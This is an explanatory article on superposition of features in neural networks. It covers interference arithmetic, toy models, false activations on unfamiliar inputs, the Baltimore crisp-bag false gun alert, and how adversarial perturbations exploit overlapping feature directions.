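# Superposition of features in neural networks and misrecognition of unseen inputs

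## What does it mean for features to share directions?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. In superposition, a layer represents more properties of the input than it has numbers, so the properties have to share those numbers. As a result, a property that is present also produces a weak signal for others that are absent. Under some conditions, that signal is strong enough for the network's answer to include something that isn't in the input.

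From the outside, such a report looks like what happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. An AI system that scans camera footage for firearms mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed him and three friends, according to the lawsuit described in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*. The complaint puts the alert's confidence at 90 per cent, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. A spokesperson for the company behind the system blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it, as reported in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. None of these accounts describes the inside of the software, so they don't show whether superposition caused the error. Poor footage or a shortage of crisp packets among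 the training images could explain it equally well.

### Features as directions

For each input, a layer outputs a list of $m$ numbers, one from each neuron. This list is the activation vector $h$, and $m$ is the layer's dimension, or width. We can picture $h$ as an arrow in a space with $m$ axes, one per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of most of this account, Elhage, Hume and colleagues treated a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. The first, looser definition is enough for the arithmetic.

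The arithmetic rests on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the layer represents several features at once by adding their directions together. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (an arrow of length one) and $a_i$ is the strength with which the feature is present, with zero for absent, then

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

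The hypothesis requires linearity only in how the network stores a feature; working out whether a photograph contains a wheel may take many nonlinear layers. Some early evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. There is also an engineering reason to expect features to lie along directions, since a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can pick out such a feature in a single step.

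The equation is an approximation. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) writes it with an "approximately equal" sign and asserts it only for inputs from a given data distribution. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adds a term for whatever in $h$ the listed features do not explain. It also cites evidence that some quantities in language models lie along curves or spread over several dimensions.

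### The interference formula

To find out how strongly feature $j$ is present, one projects the activation vector onto $v_j$. The operation is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For two arrows of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 when they coincide, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The value that comes out is the readout of feature $j$. Putting the sum for $h$ into the projection gives

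$$v_j \cdot h \;=\; a_j\,(v_j \cdot v_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i) \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

because $v_j \cdot v_j = 1$. The first part, $a_j$, is the true strength of the feature. The second part is interference: every other active feature contributes its own strength times the overlap of its direction with $v_j$.

Suppose the directions for "wheel" and "floppy ear" have an overlap of 0.3. A picture with a wheel at strength 1 and no ear gives an ear readout of 0.3. If the overlap were −0.3, a wheel alone would make the ear readout negative, and a picture with both would give an ear readout lower than the ear's actual strength. If the directions were at right angles, neither feature would affect the other's readout.

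### Why a network can afford overlap

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some pair must overlap, and the theory of such arrangements says by how much. For $n$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}},$$

a result known as the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it comes to 0.03, which is small. If one tolerates a small fixed overlap between every pair, the number of directions that fit even grows exponentially with the dimension.

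Small overlaps add up, though. Shi and colleagues also give a lower limit of $n(n-m)/m$ on the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs, which in the same example is an average of 9 per feature. Suppose that the features occur independently of one another, each at strength 1 on half of all inputs. For a feature whose squared overlaps sum to 9, the interference then has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than the feature's own signal of 1. If each feature occurs on one input in a thousand instead, so that about ten are active at a time, the standard deviation drops to about 0.1. The directions are the same in both cases, so the drop comes from sparsity, the condition that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input.

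Most real features seem to be sparse in this sense. Few patches of an image contain a dog's head, and few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King.

An interference of 0.1 or 0.3 is still an error, but a network can remove it with a bias and a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A bias is a fixed number added to the readout, and a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A bias of −0.3 reduces the spurious ear readout of 0.3 to zero. It also reduces the readout of a real ear at strength 1 to 0.7, which the network can correct by using longer feature directions. Negative interference on an absent feature does not need the bias, because the ReLU sets it to zero.

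Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature $a_i$ is independently 1 (present) with probability $p$ and 0 (absent) otherwise. The features are stored in opposite directions, so that $h = a_1 - a_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second. Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and both outputs are zero. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and treating the other as always absent has an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing therefore has the lower error of these two schemes whenever $p$ is below one half, and its error is fifty times lower when each feature occurs in one of every hundred inputs.

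The ReLU is essential to this because the best linear readout of either feature leaves half of its variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without anyone building them in. Their network is about as small as a network can be. Its input is synthetic: a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature, each of them zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

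$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, but training can give them any length. Each entry of $x'$ is therefore the readout from the previous section plus a bias, passed through a ReLU. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

When a ReLU network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, it stores more of them as they become sparser. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stores only as many features as it has dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

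The loss shows why. In very sparse data, almost every input that contains anything contains just one feature. For a single feature at strength 1 the loss splits into two sums,

$$\sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ its column. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second is the penalty for interference, and it vanishes for any pair whose overlap plus bias is zero or negative. Training therefore favours directions that point away from each other, and tolerates slight positive overlaps if a negative bias can absorb them. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, in which mutually repelling charges spread out over a sphere.

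In a larger version, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions again fell into regular shapes, many of them in separate blocks at right angles to one another. The authors measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

with $\hat W_i$ for the column scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$. The measured values clustered at fractions that belong to particular shapes.

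| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

These shapes also show where the storage fails. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the triangle with colour, placing red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) then has exactly the same activation vector as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so no later computation can separate them. The confusion disappears if at most two of the three primaries ever occur together, because the salmon pink is then no longer a possible input.

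The pentagon has a worse failure, in which an absent feature is read as present and two present features are read as absent. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while directions two steps apart overlap by −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU therefore removes all interference when only one feature is active. But when the two features on either side of an absent third are both active at full strength, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along the third. The absent feature has a readout of 0.62, or 0.31 after the bias, so it passes through the ReLU. The two present features partly cancel each other, leaving each with a readout of 0.19, which the bias makes negative and the ReLU sets to zero.

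In a false activation, a readout indicates that a feature is present when the input does not have it. This can happen when several overlapping features contribute to the same vector, called a blended activation, and the readout identifies the wrong one. This combination of features is so rare during training that it hardly affects the average loss.

For larger layers, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove similarly different guarantees for typical and worst-case inputs. If the feature directions are suitably spread and the active features are drawn at random, a ReLU and a bias recover the correct set with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order $m/\log n$. The guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to order $\sqrt{m}$ active features. Between these limits, recovery is very likely for a random input but not guaranteed for every combination.

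Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat polygons are partly a quirk of their model. One simplification is that the features in most of their experiments are independent, whereas features in real data often occur together, as wheels and roads do. When they made features occur together, the network placed those features at right angles if it had room and side by side if it did not. It gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. They also reported preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them, although their true class is unchanged.

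Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Words that tend to appear together received overlapping directions, and the overlap helped. For example, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", which is usually correct. The effect was strongest when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does. Interference can therefore act as a guess based on which features occurred together in the training data, rather than as noise. Prieto and colleagues note that the interference will match the truth less well on data with different correlations. This matters more for unfamiliar inputs than the polygons do, because the same overlap can produce both helpful and false guesses.

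### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Researchers find such neurons widely in neural networks. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, because a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But the presence of polysemantic neurons does not establish that a network uses superposition.

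If two neurons each represent one feature, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features and looks polysemantic, because that depends on how the feature directions lie relative to the neuron axes. Interference depends only on how the directions lie relative to each other. They are still at right angles, so the interference formula gives zero for both features and each readout is exact.

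Polysemantic neurons can also come from the way a network computes. A small network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons respond to both numbers, even though two numbers don't need to share neurons. Even so, according to the essay, superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

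For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions and leave neurons out of it. They take the definition from Prieto and colleagues, and it has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, and if some single decoder, meaning any rule that computes feature values from $h$, recovers all of them to within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The measure of recovery is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for:

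$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a_i-\hat a_i)^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}[a_i]} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the decoder's estimate of $a_i$. The overlap condition rules out the rotated pair above. The recovery condition rules out a mere heap of crowded directions from which nothing useful can come back.

Recovery here is an average over inputs. For the two features in opposite directions, $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or 0.99 when each feature occurs once in a hundred inputs ($p = 0.01$). The network gets this nearly perfect score even though it fails whenever the two features occur together.

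Researchers can look up a toy model's feature directions in $W$, but they have to estimate those of a trained network, commonly with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate for a feature of the original network, though a good reconstruction does not prove that the latents are the features the network uses.

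### Class scores and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. It gives each class a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_l e^{z_l}$. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give about 94, 5 and 2 per cent, and so do scores of −6, −9 and −10, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent over the listed classes, so unless the designers include a class for "none of these", the network assigns even an input that fits none of the classes to one of them, sometimes with high confidence.

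An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier that has only seen photographs of animals. An unfamiliar combination of familiar parts can also be out-of-distribution. A stimulus mixture, by contrast, is an input that combines several things, such as two overlaid photographs or two objects in one scene, and it may be ordinary for a network that has seen many such mixtures. $R^2$ is based on averages over the data for which the features were measured, so a layer can store its features almost perfectly by that standard and still produce a false activation on an out-of-distribution input.

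## How can shared directions make a network recognise something that is absent?

In an opposite pair, a triangle or a tetrahedron, every overlap between feature directions is negative, so a present feature can lower the readout of an absent one but cannot raise it. The pentagon also has positive overlaps, so two present features can together produce a readout for a third that is absent. An example that names the pentagon's five directions shows what this error looks like and how confident the network can be in it.

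### Fur plus a window makes a wheel

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents five features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle: "wheel" at 0 degrees, "fur" at 72, "water" at 144, "text" at 216 and "window" at 288. The input is a photograph of a cat at a window. It contains fur and a window, each at strength 1, and none of the other three features. The activation vector is the sum of two directions:

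$$h = (\cos 72^\circ, \sin 72^\circ) + (\cos 288^\circ, \sin 288^\circ) = (0.309,\ 0.951) + (0.309,\ -0.951) = (0.618,\ 0).$$

The vertical parts cancel and the horizontal parts add, so the vector points exactly along the direction for "wheel". Projecting it onto the five directions gives the readouts below. The last column shows the softmax of ten times the readouts, with the features treated as classes.

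| Feature | Direction | In the photograph? | Readout | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0° | no | 0.618 | 97.3% |
| Fur | 72° | yes | 0.191 | 1.4% |
| Water | 144° | no | −0.500 | below 0.01% |
| Text | 216° | no | −0.500 | below 0.01% |
| Window | 288° | yes | 0.191 | 1.4% |

If the network reports every feature with a readout above 0.35, it reports a wheel and misses both the fur and the window. A threshold of 0.3 gives the same result here but is slightly too low in general, because a single feature at full strength gives each of its neighbours a readout of 0.309. Any threshold between 0.309 and 0.618 correctly identifies each of the five features when it occurs alone at full strength, but fails on this photograph.

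As the previous section showed, a bias and a ReLU don't remove this error. Later layers can't correct it either, because a faint wheel alone, at strength 0.618, produces the same activation vector.

The probability of 97 per cent gives hardly any warning of the error, since a picture with only a wheel would get 99.8 per cent. But the high figure depends on the factor of ten. If the scores equalled the readouts, "wheel" would still come first, but with only 34 per cent. The overlaps determine which class comes first, and the scale of the scores determines how high its probability is.

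"Wheel" has the highest readout whenever the weaker of the two present features is at least 0.62 times as strong as the other. Of the ten possible pairs, five are neighbours on the pentagon, such as wheel and fur, and the network reads those correctly. Each of the other five produces a false activation of the feature between its members.

If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, one of the five bad pairs appears on its own in only about one in 2,000 training inputs. If someone then uses the network on photographs of cats at windows, it makes the error every time.

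### The same error in hundreds of dimensions

Interference is usually weaker than a two-dimensional example suggests, because real layers have many more dimensions, though they also represent much more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 word pieces from 4,096 dimensions.

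A rough estimate for such layers is easy to derive if the directions are random. Choose the axes so that the direction $v_j$ of an absent feature is the first axis. Its overlap with another direction is then simply that direction's first component. The squares of the $m$ components of a direction of length one add up to 1, so each square is $1/m$ on average, and the overlap has mean zero and variance $1/m$. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add up independently, and the interference on the absent feature has a standard deviation of

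$$\sigma = \sqrt{k/m}.$$

A false activation occurs when the interference exceeds the threshold $t$. With $N$ absent features, the expected number of false activations is about $N \cdot Q(t/\sigma)$, where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. For 512 dimensions, 5,000 absent features and a threshold of 0.5, this gives:

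| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Threshold in standard deviations | Expected false activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 29 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 184 |

Going from five active features to twenty doubles the standard deviation but multiplies the false activations by about 27,000, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off steeply. With twenty active features, the layer still detects nearly all of them, but it also falsely activates for nearly thirty that are absent. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false activations to about one per input, but the layer then misses about one true feature.

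The figure of 5,000 features is invented, and the calculation rests on three assumptions.

- All active features have strength 1. At strength 2, five features produce as much interference as twenty do at strength 1.
- The interference follows a normal distribution even five standard deviations out. For random directions this is close, and it slightly overstates the risk.
- The directions are random. This is the doubtful one, because training chooses them.

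Training cannot make the overlaps much smaller overall. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on total squared overlap. For about 5,000 directions of length one in 512 dimensions, this limit implies a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least 0.042, which is only about 5 per cent below the 0.044 of random directions. But training can affect which features overlap, and with which sign, so that the overlaps rarely add up on the training inputs. They may add up more often on unfamiliar inputs.

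### New combinations of familiar features

Training penalises an error only if it occurs on a training input. It therefore pushes the directions and biases towards keeping the total interference on absent features low for combinations of features that occur in the training data, but not for combinations that never occur. If a network has never received fur and a window together, nothing in its training would stop their contributions to "wheel" from adding up.

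The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues put features that occur together at right angles if there is room. When a network had ten dimensions for two sets of ten such features, features from one set overlapped with features from the other. An input with a few features from each set would be an unseen combination for this network, and it would activate features whose directions training had left overlapping.

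In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on words from Wikipedia, the readout for "Beatles" depended heavily on related words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words added to the readout. For 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better in context than in isolation. When similar passages lacked the word, the negative bias and the ReLU kept the readout low.

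The network could therefore miss the word when a text mentions the band among unusual words, and could falsely detect it when a text contains unusually many related words. Neither outcome is certain. Prieto and colleagues also found that the effects of the twelve months on the readout for "Christmas" nearly cancel out, although "December" alone raises it, so more related words do not always produce a higher readout.

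However, most new combinations of features are harmless in a wide layer with few active features. There are more than $10^{16}$ ways to choose five features out of 5,000, so almost any exact combination is new to a network. By the random estimate, only about one in a thousand of these combinations produces a false activation. The pentagon, where half of all pairs fail, is a poor guide to how often false activations occur in such a layer.

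### More features, or stronger ones, than in training

Having more active features than in training is a bigger risk. Training sets the bias to suit the usual amount of interference, and the bias then stays fixed. If a layer learned from pictures with about five active features and then receives a crowded street scene with twenty, the random estimate rises from one false activation in a thousand pictures to nearly thirty in every picture. This can happen even if each of the twenty features, and every pair of them, appeared in training. More generally, Elhage and colleagues explain that when features are less sparse than the arrangement allows for, their interference adds up, and several different sets of features could explain the same activation vector.

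Stronger activations have the same effect. Doubling the strength of every feature doubles the interference but leaves the bias unchanged. An image with unusually high contrast might do this, if the layer's activations grow with contrast.

We cannot tell from the estimate whether unfamiliar inputs activate more features or activate them more strongly. They may just as well activate few features, and weakly.

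### Content for which the network has no feature

A network that has never encountered a microscope probably has no feature for one. A picture of a microscope still produces an activation vector, but the known features may explain only part of it. The unexplained part, $\xi$, adds $v_j\cdot \xi$ to the readout of feature $j$.

If $\xi$ points in a random direction, this extra term has a standard deviation of $\lVert \xi \rVert / \sqrt m$. An unexplained part of length 4.5 in 512 dimensions therefore causes about as much interference as twenty active features, and the layer represents the microscope using whichever known features happen to point in a similar direction to $\xi$.

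This error can occur without superposition. A layer with 512 features at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions has no unused direction either, so the unexplained part has to appear as a mixture of known features. Superposition makes false activations more common because the unexplained part can overlap with more features. For the same vector and a threshold of 0.5, the estimate is about three false activations with 512 features and nearly thirty with 5,000.

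The damage depends on the length of $\xi$, which can be small. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, report that some images of unknown objects produce low activation overall, for example when the object takes up little of the picture. The familiarity hypothesis builds on that possibility, proposing that an unfamiliar input is detectable in a network mainly by a lack of familiar features.

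### Small crafted changes

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker can deliberately make a network detect an absent feature. The attacker picks that feature as the target and changes the input to slightly activate many features that overlap with it. Each one's contribution to the target's readout is negligible, but they all push it in the same direction, so their sum can exceed what the bias removes.

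In the random estimate, about half of 5,000 features in 512 dimensions overlap positively with the target, by 0.035 on average. Raising each of these 2,500 features by just 0.006 adds 0.53 to the target's readout, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Raising 2,500 features chosen without regard to the target by the same amount would typically shift its readout by only 0.013, up or down, about a fortieth as much.

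Sparsity normally protects against this. Shi and colleagues point out that if at most $k$ features are active, with strengths of at most 1, the interference cannot exceed $k$ times the largest overlap. The attack gets around this limit by activating thousands of features very weakly. Stevinson and colleagues likewise note that natural inputs activate few features, which keeps the interference manageable, but an attacker can produce combinations that never occur in natural data.

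The calculation may overstate what an attacker can do, because it assumes that he can adjust each feature separately, and changes to the pixels of a photograph may not allow that. But Gorton and Lewis note that he can exploit the overlaps in every layer, so that errors in one layer feed into the next. Experiments on toy networks and image classifiers have tested parts of this account.

### Interference and resemblance

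A network that labels a wolf "husky" has also recognised something that is absent, but the error need not involve overlap between unrelated features. Wolves and huskies both have pointed ears, long muzzles and thick fur, and the network may detect all of these correctly. If its list of classes has no entry for wolves, "husky" is the class with the most evidence, and a person choosing from the same list would probably choose it too. This differs from the photograph of the cat, in which nothing looks like a wheel.

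Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that a network with superposition is a noisy simulation of a much larger network that represents the same features without interference. The larger network would not detect a wheel at the cat's window, but it would still misclassify the wolf as a husky. This defines the difference between the two errors but offers no way to measure it, because nobody can write down the larger network for a trained model.

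For that reason it is often hard to tell which kind of error a real example is. Bendale and Boult describe a classifier with 1,000 classes that classified a fish of an unknown kind as a hammerhead shark and an image of rocks as a baseball. The fish error is probably a case of resemblance. Bendale and Boult point out that sharks share many visual features with whales and large fish, and that the scores of these classes tend to rise together. The cause of the rock error is less clear. A rounded rock looks a little like a ball, but the class scores alone can't show whether that resemblance caused the error.

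They also show a photograph of a hammerhead that the network labelled "scuba diver" after nearly invisible changes to its pixels. Resemblance explains this error poorly, because the picture still looks far more like a hammerhead than a diver. Interference is one of several possible causes.

The two also mix in trained networks, because features that often occur together can end up with overlapping directions. Suppose a network has learned mostly from dogs, and its directions for "fur" and "pointed ears" overlap. If a dog's ears are outside the frame, its fur still raises the readout for pointed ears, which is a sensible guess. An otter's fur also raises that readout, although otters have small round ears. This mistake has the same arithmetic as interference, but it comes from a real regularity in the training data, and to an observer it would look like confusion between similar animals.

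### Confident errors without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. It is also sufficient but not necessary for confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, which have at least three other causes.

One cause of misrecognition is the closed list of classes, which forces the network to assign a rock to one of them even if none fits. A probability threshold can reject the image only if the network gives every class a low probability, and Bendale and Boult write that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Adding an "other" class trained on miscellaneous images covers the things in those images, but no training set can contain every object that might appear in an input.

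A classifier can also rely on a shortcut, a cue that happened to accompany a class in the training data. If nearly all the huskies in the training photographs stood in snow, a network could do well in training by treating snow as evidence for "husky". It might then label a wolf in the snow, or an empty snowy hillside, as a husky with high confidence. The network detects the snow correctly but gives it too much weight, and adding dimensions would not fix that.

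The third cause lies in the ReLU itself. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100 per cent along almost any straight line that leads away from the origin. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class $k$ is

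$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(u_k\cdot x) + c_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $c_k$ are fixed for the region. The gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $\alpha/2$, the confidence is 62 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.3 per cent at $\alpha = 10$.

The proof needs only one mild condition, that no two classes have the same $u_k$ in the region. It does not depend on how many features the network represents or whether their directions overlap, so a network with a separate dimension for every feature behaves the same way. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

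Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be moved arbitrarily far away and remain a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to photographs. They tested the idea on four classifiers by scaling up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. After they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each network's confidence still exceeded 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of them.

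Ordinary unfamiliar images also received high confidence, though less than familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 95 per cent on new photographs from those classes and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the new photographs from the ten classes also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

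These measurements don't distinguish between the possible causes. The network must choose from a closed list of ten labels, so every house number gets one of them, and interference between features inside the network may have helped decide which. Crowding among the ten class directions is a less likely cause, because any layer with at least ten dimensions can hold them all at right angles.

The growth in confidence far from the data, at least, depends on the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues show that a classifier whose scores fade with distance from the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far enough away. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that it dominates the original ones when the input is far enough from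 the training data.

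## Have experiments shown that shared directions cause misclassification?

According to the random estimate, most combinations of features do no harm in a wide layer. Testing a network on unfamiliar inputs one by one could therefore take a long time to produce a false activation, and the experimenter would then have to show that interference caused it. Adversarial examples shorten the search because the attacker uses the network's weights to find the small change to an input that most damages the answer. A good search should find any weakness that overlapping directions create near that input, so adversarial examples are the main test of whether superposition causes errors.

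The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how fast the network's error would grow as each input value changes. It then moves all the values a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest, and repeats. If the total change exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$, PGD scales it back. Some experiments measure the change by its length (the L2 norm), others by the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm).

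### Attacks on the toy model

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the readout of feature $i$ by $W_i \cdot W\delta$. If $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$, the shift is largest when $\delta$ is proportional to the vector of dot products between $W_i$ and every feature direction, including $W_i$ itself. The shift then equals $\varepsilon$ times the length of that vector.

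For a feature with a direction of length one and no overlaps, the list is (1, 0, 0, ...), so the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon$. In the pentagon, the list is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), with length 1.58. An attacker with the same budget can therefore shift the readout up to 58 per cent further by also changing the other four features. This calculation ignores the bias and the ReLU, which block some of these shifts.

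Elhage and colleagues calculated their attacks directly from the weights, limiting each change to the input to one tenth of the average input length. They did not use gradients because a ReLU's gradient is zero wherever its output is zero, so a gradient search can miss a real weakness. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, which was the first experimental evidence linking the two.

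Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to gradient attacks. They trained 30 networks of the same type, each with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions, and varied the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.1. They measured superposition by the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Learned directions have a length of about one, so this sum divided by the number of dimensions is roughly the number of features per dimension. The attack added a little random noise to move inputs off the flat parts of the ReLUs, then took one gradient step with a budget of 10 per cent of the average input length. Gorton and Lewis compared the damage to each network with the damage to the network trained on the densest data, which has no superposition.

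Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. For calculated attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between the two across the networks was about 0.99. For gradient attacks, the one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability among networks that store their features in opposite pairs, possibly because each feature overlaps with only one other that an attacker can use against it. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they conjecture that some patterns of interference are easier to exploit than others, even at the same overall level of superposition.

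These networks have no classes, so the experiment doesn't test misclassification. The attack increases the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the network's output and its input. The experiment also has a confound, because changing the sparsity changes both the superposition and the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because fewer ReLUs are active on sparser inputs and so less of the attack gets through. They also see the same trend in networks whose superposition differs because of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) rather than sparsity alone.

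### A task with a known answer

To show misclassification, an experiment needs a task in which the true class is still known after the attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They later revised the paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, changing the title and some figures.

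The input consists of $k$ groups of numbers, one per class. The numbers are sparse and random, as in the toy model. The true class is the group with the largest sum. A linear layer $W_e$ compresses the input to $m$ numbers, fewer than there are classes, and a second linear layer expands these to $k$ class scores. The main version has no biases or ReLUs and relies on the softmax to keep small amounts of interference from mattering. The results were also checked on a version with biases and ReLUs.

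After any change to the input, adding up each group again gives the true class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the true class.

In the trained networks, all the inputs of one class have roughly the same direction, and the score of a class is the projection of the activation vector onto that direction. To change the answer from class $a$ to class $b$, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, $z_b - z_a = (v_b - v_a)\cdot h$. A change $\delta$ to the input adds

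$$(v_b - v_a)\cdot W_e\,\delta \;=\; \delta \cdot g, \qquad g = W_e^{\top}(v_b - v_a).$$

For a fixed length, $\delta \cdot g$ is largest when $\delta$ is parallel to $g$, so the best change is

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad \text{with each } \delta^{*}_i \text{ proportional to } v_i\cdot(v_b - v_a).$$

The attacker should therefore raise every input whose direction overlaps more with the target class than with the true class, and lower every input whose direction overlaps more with the true class.

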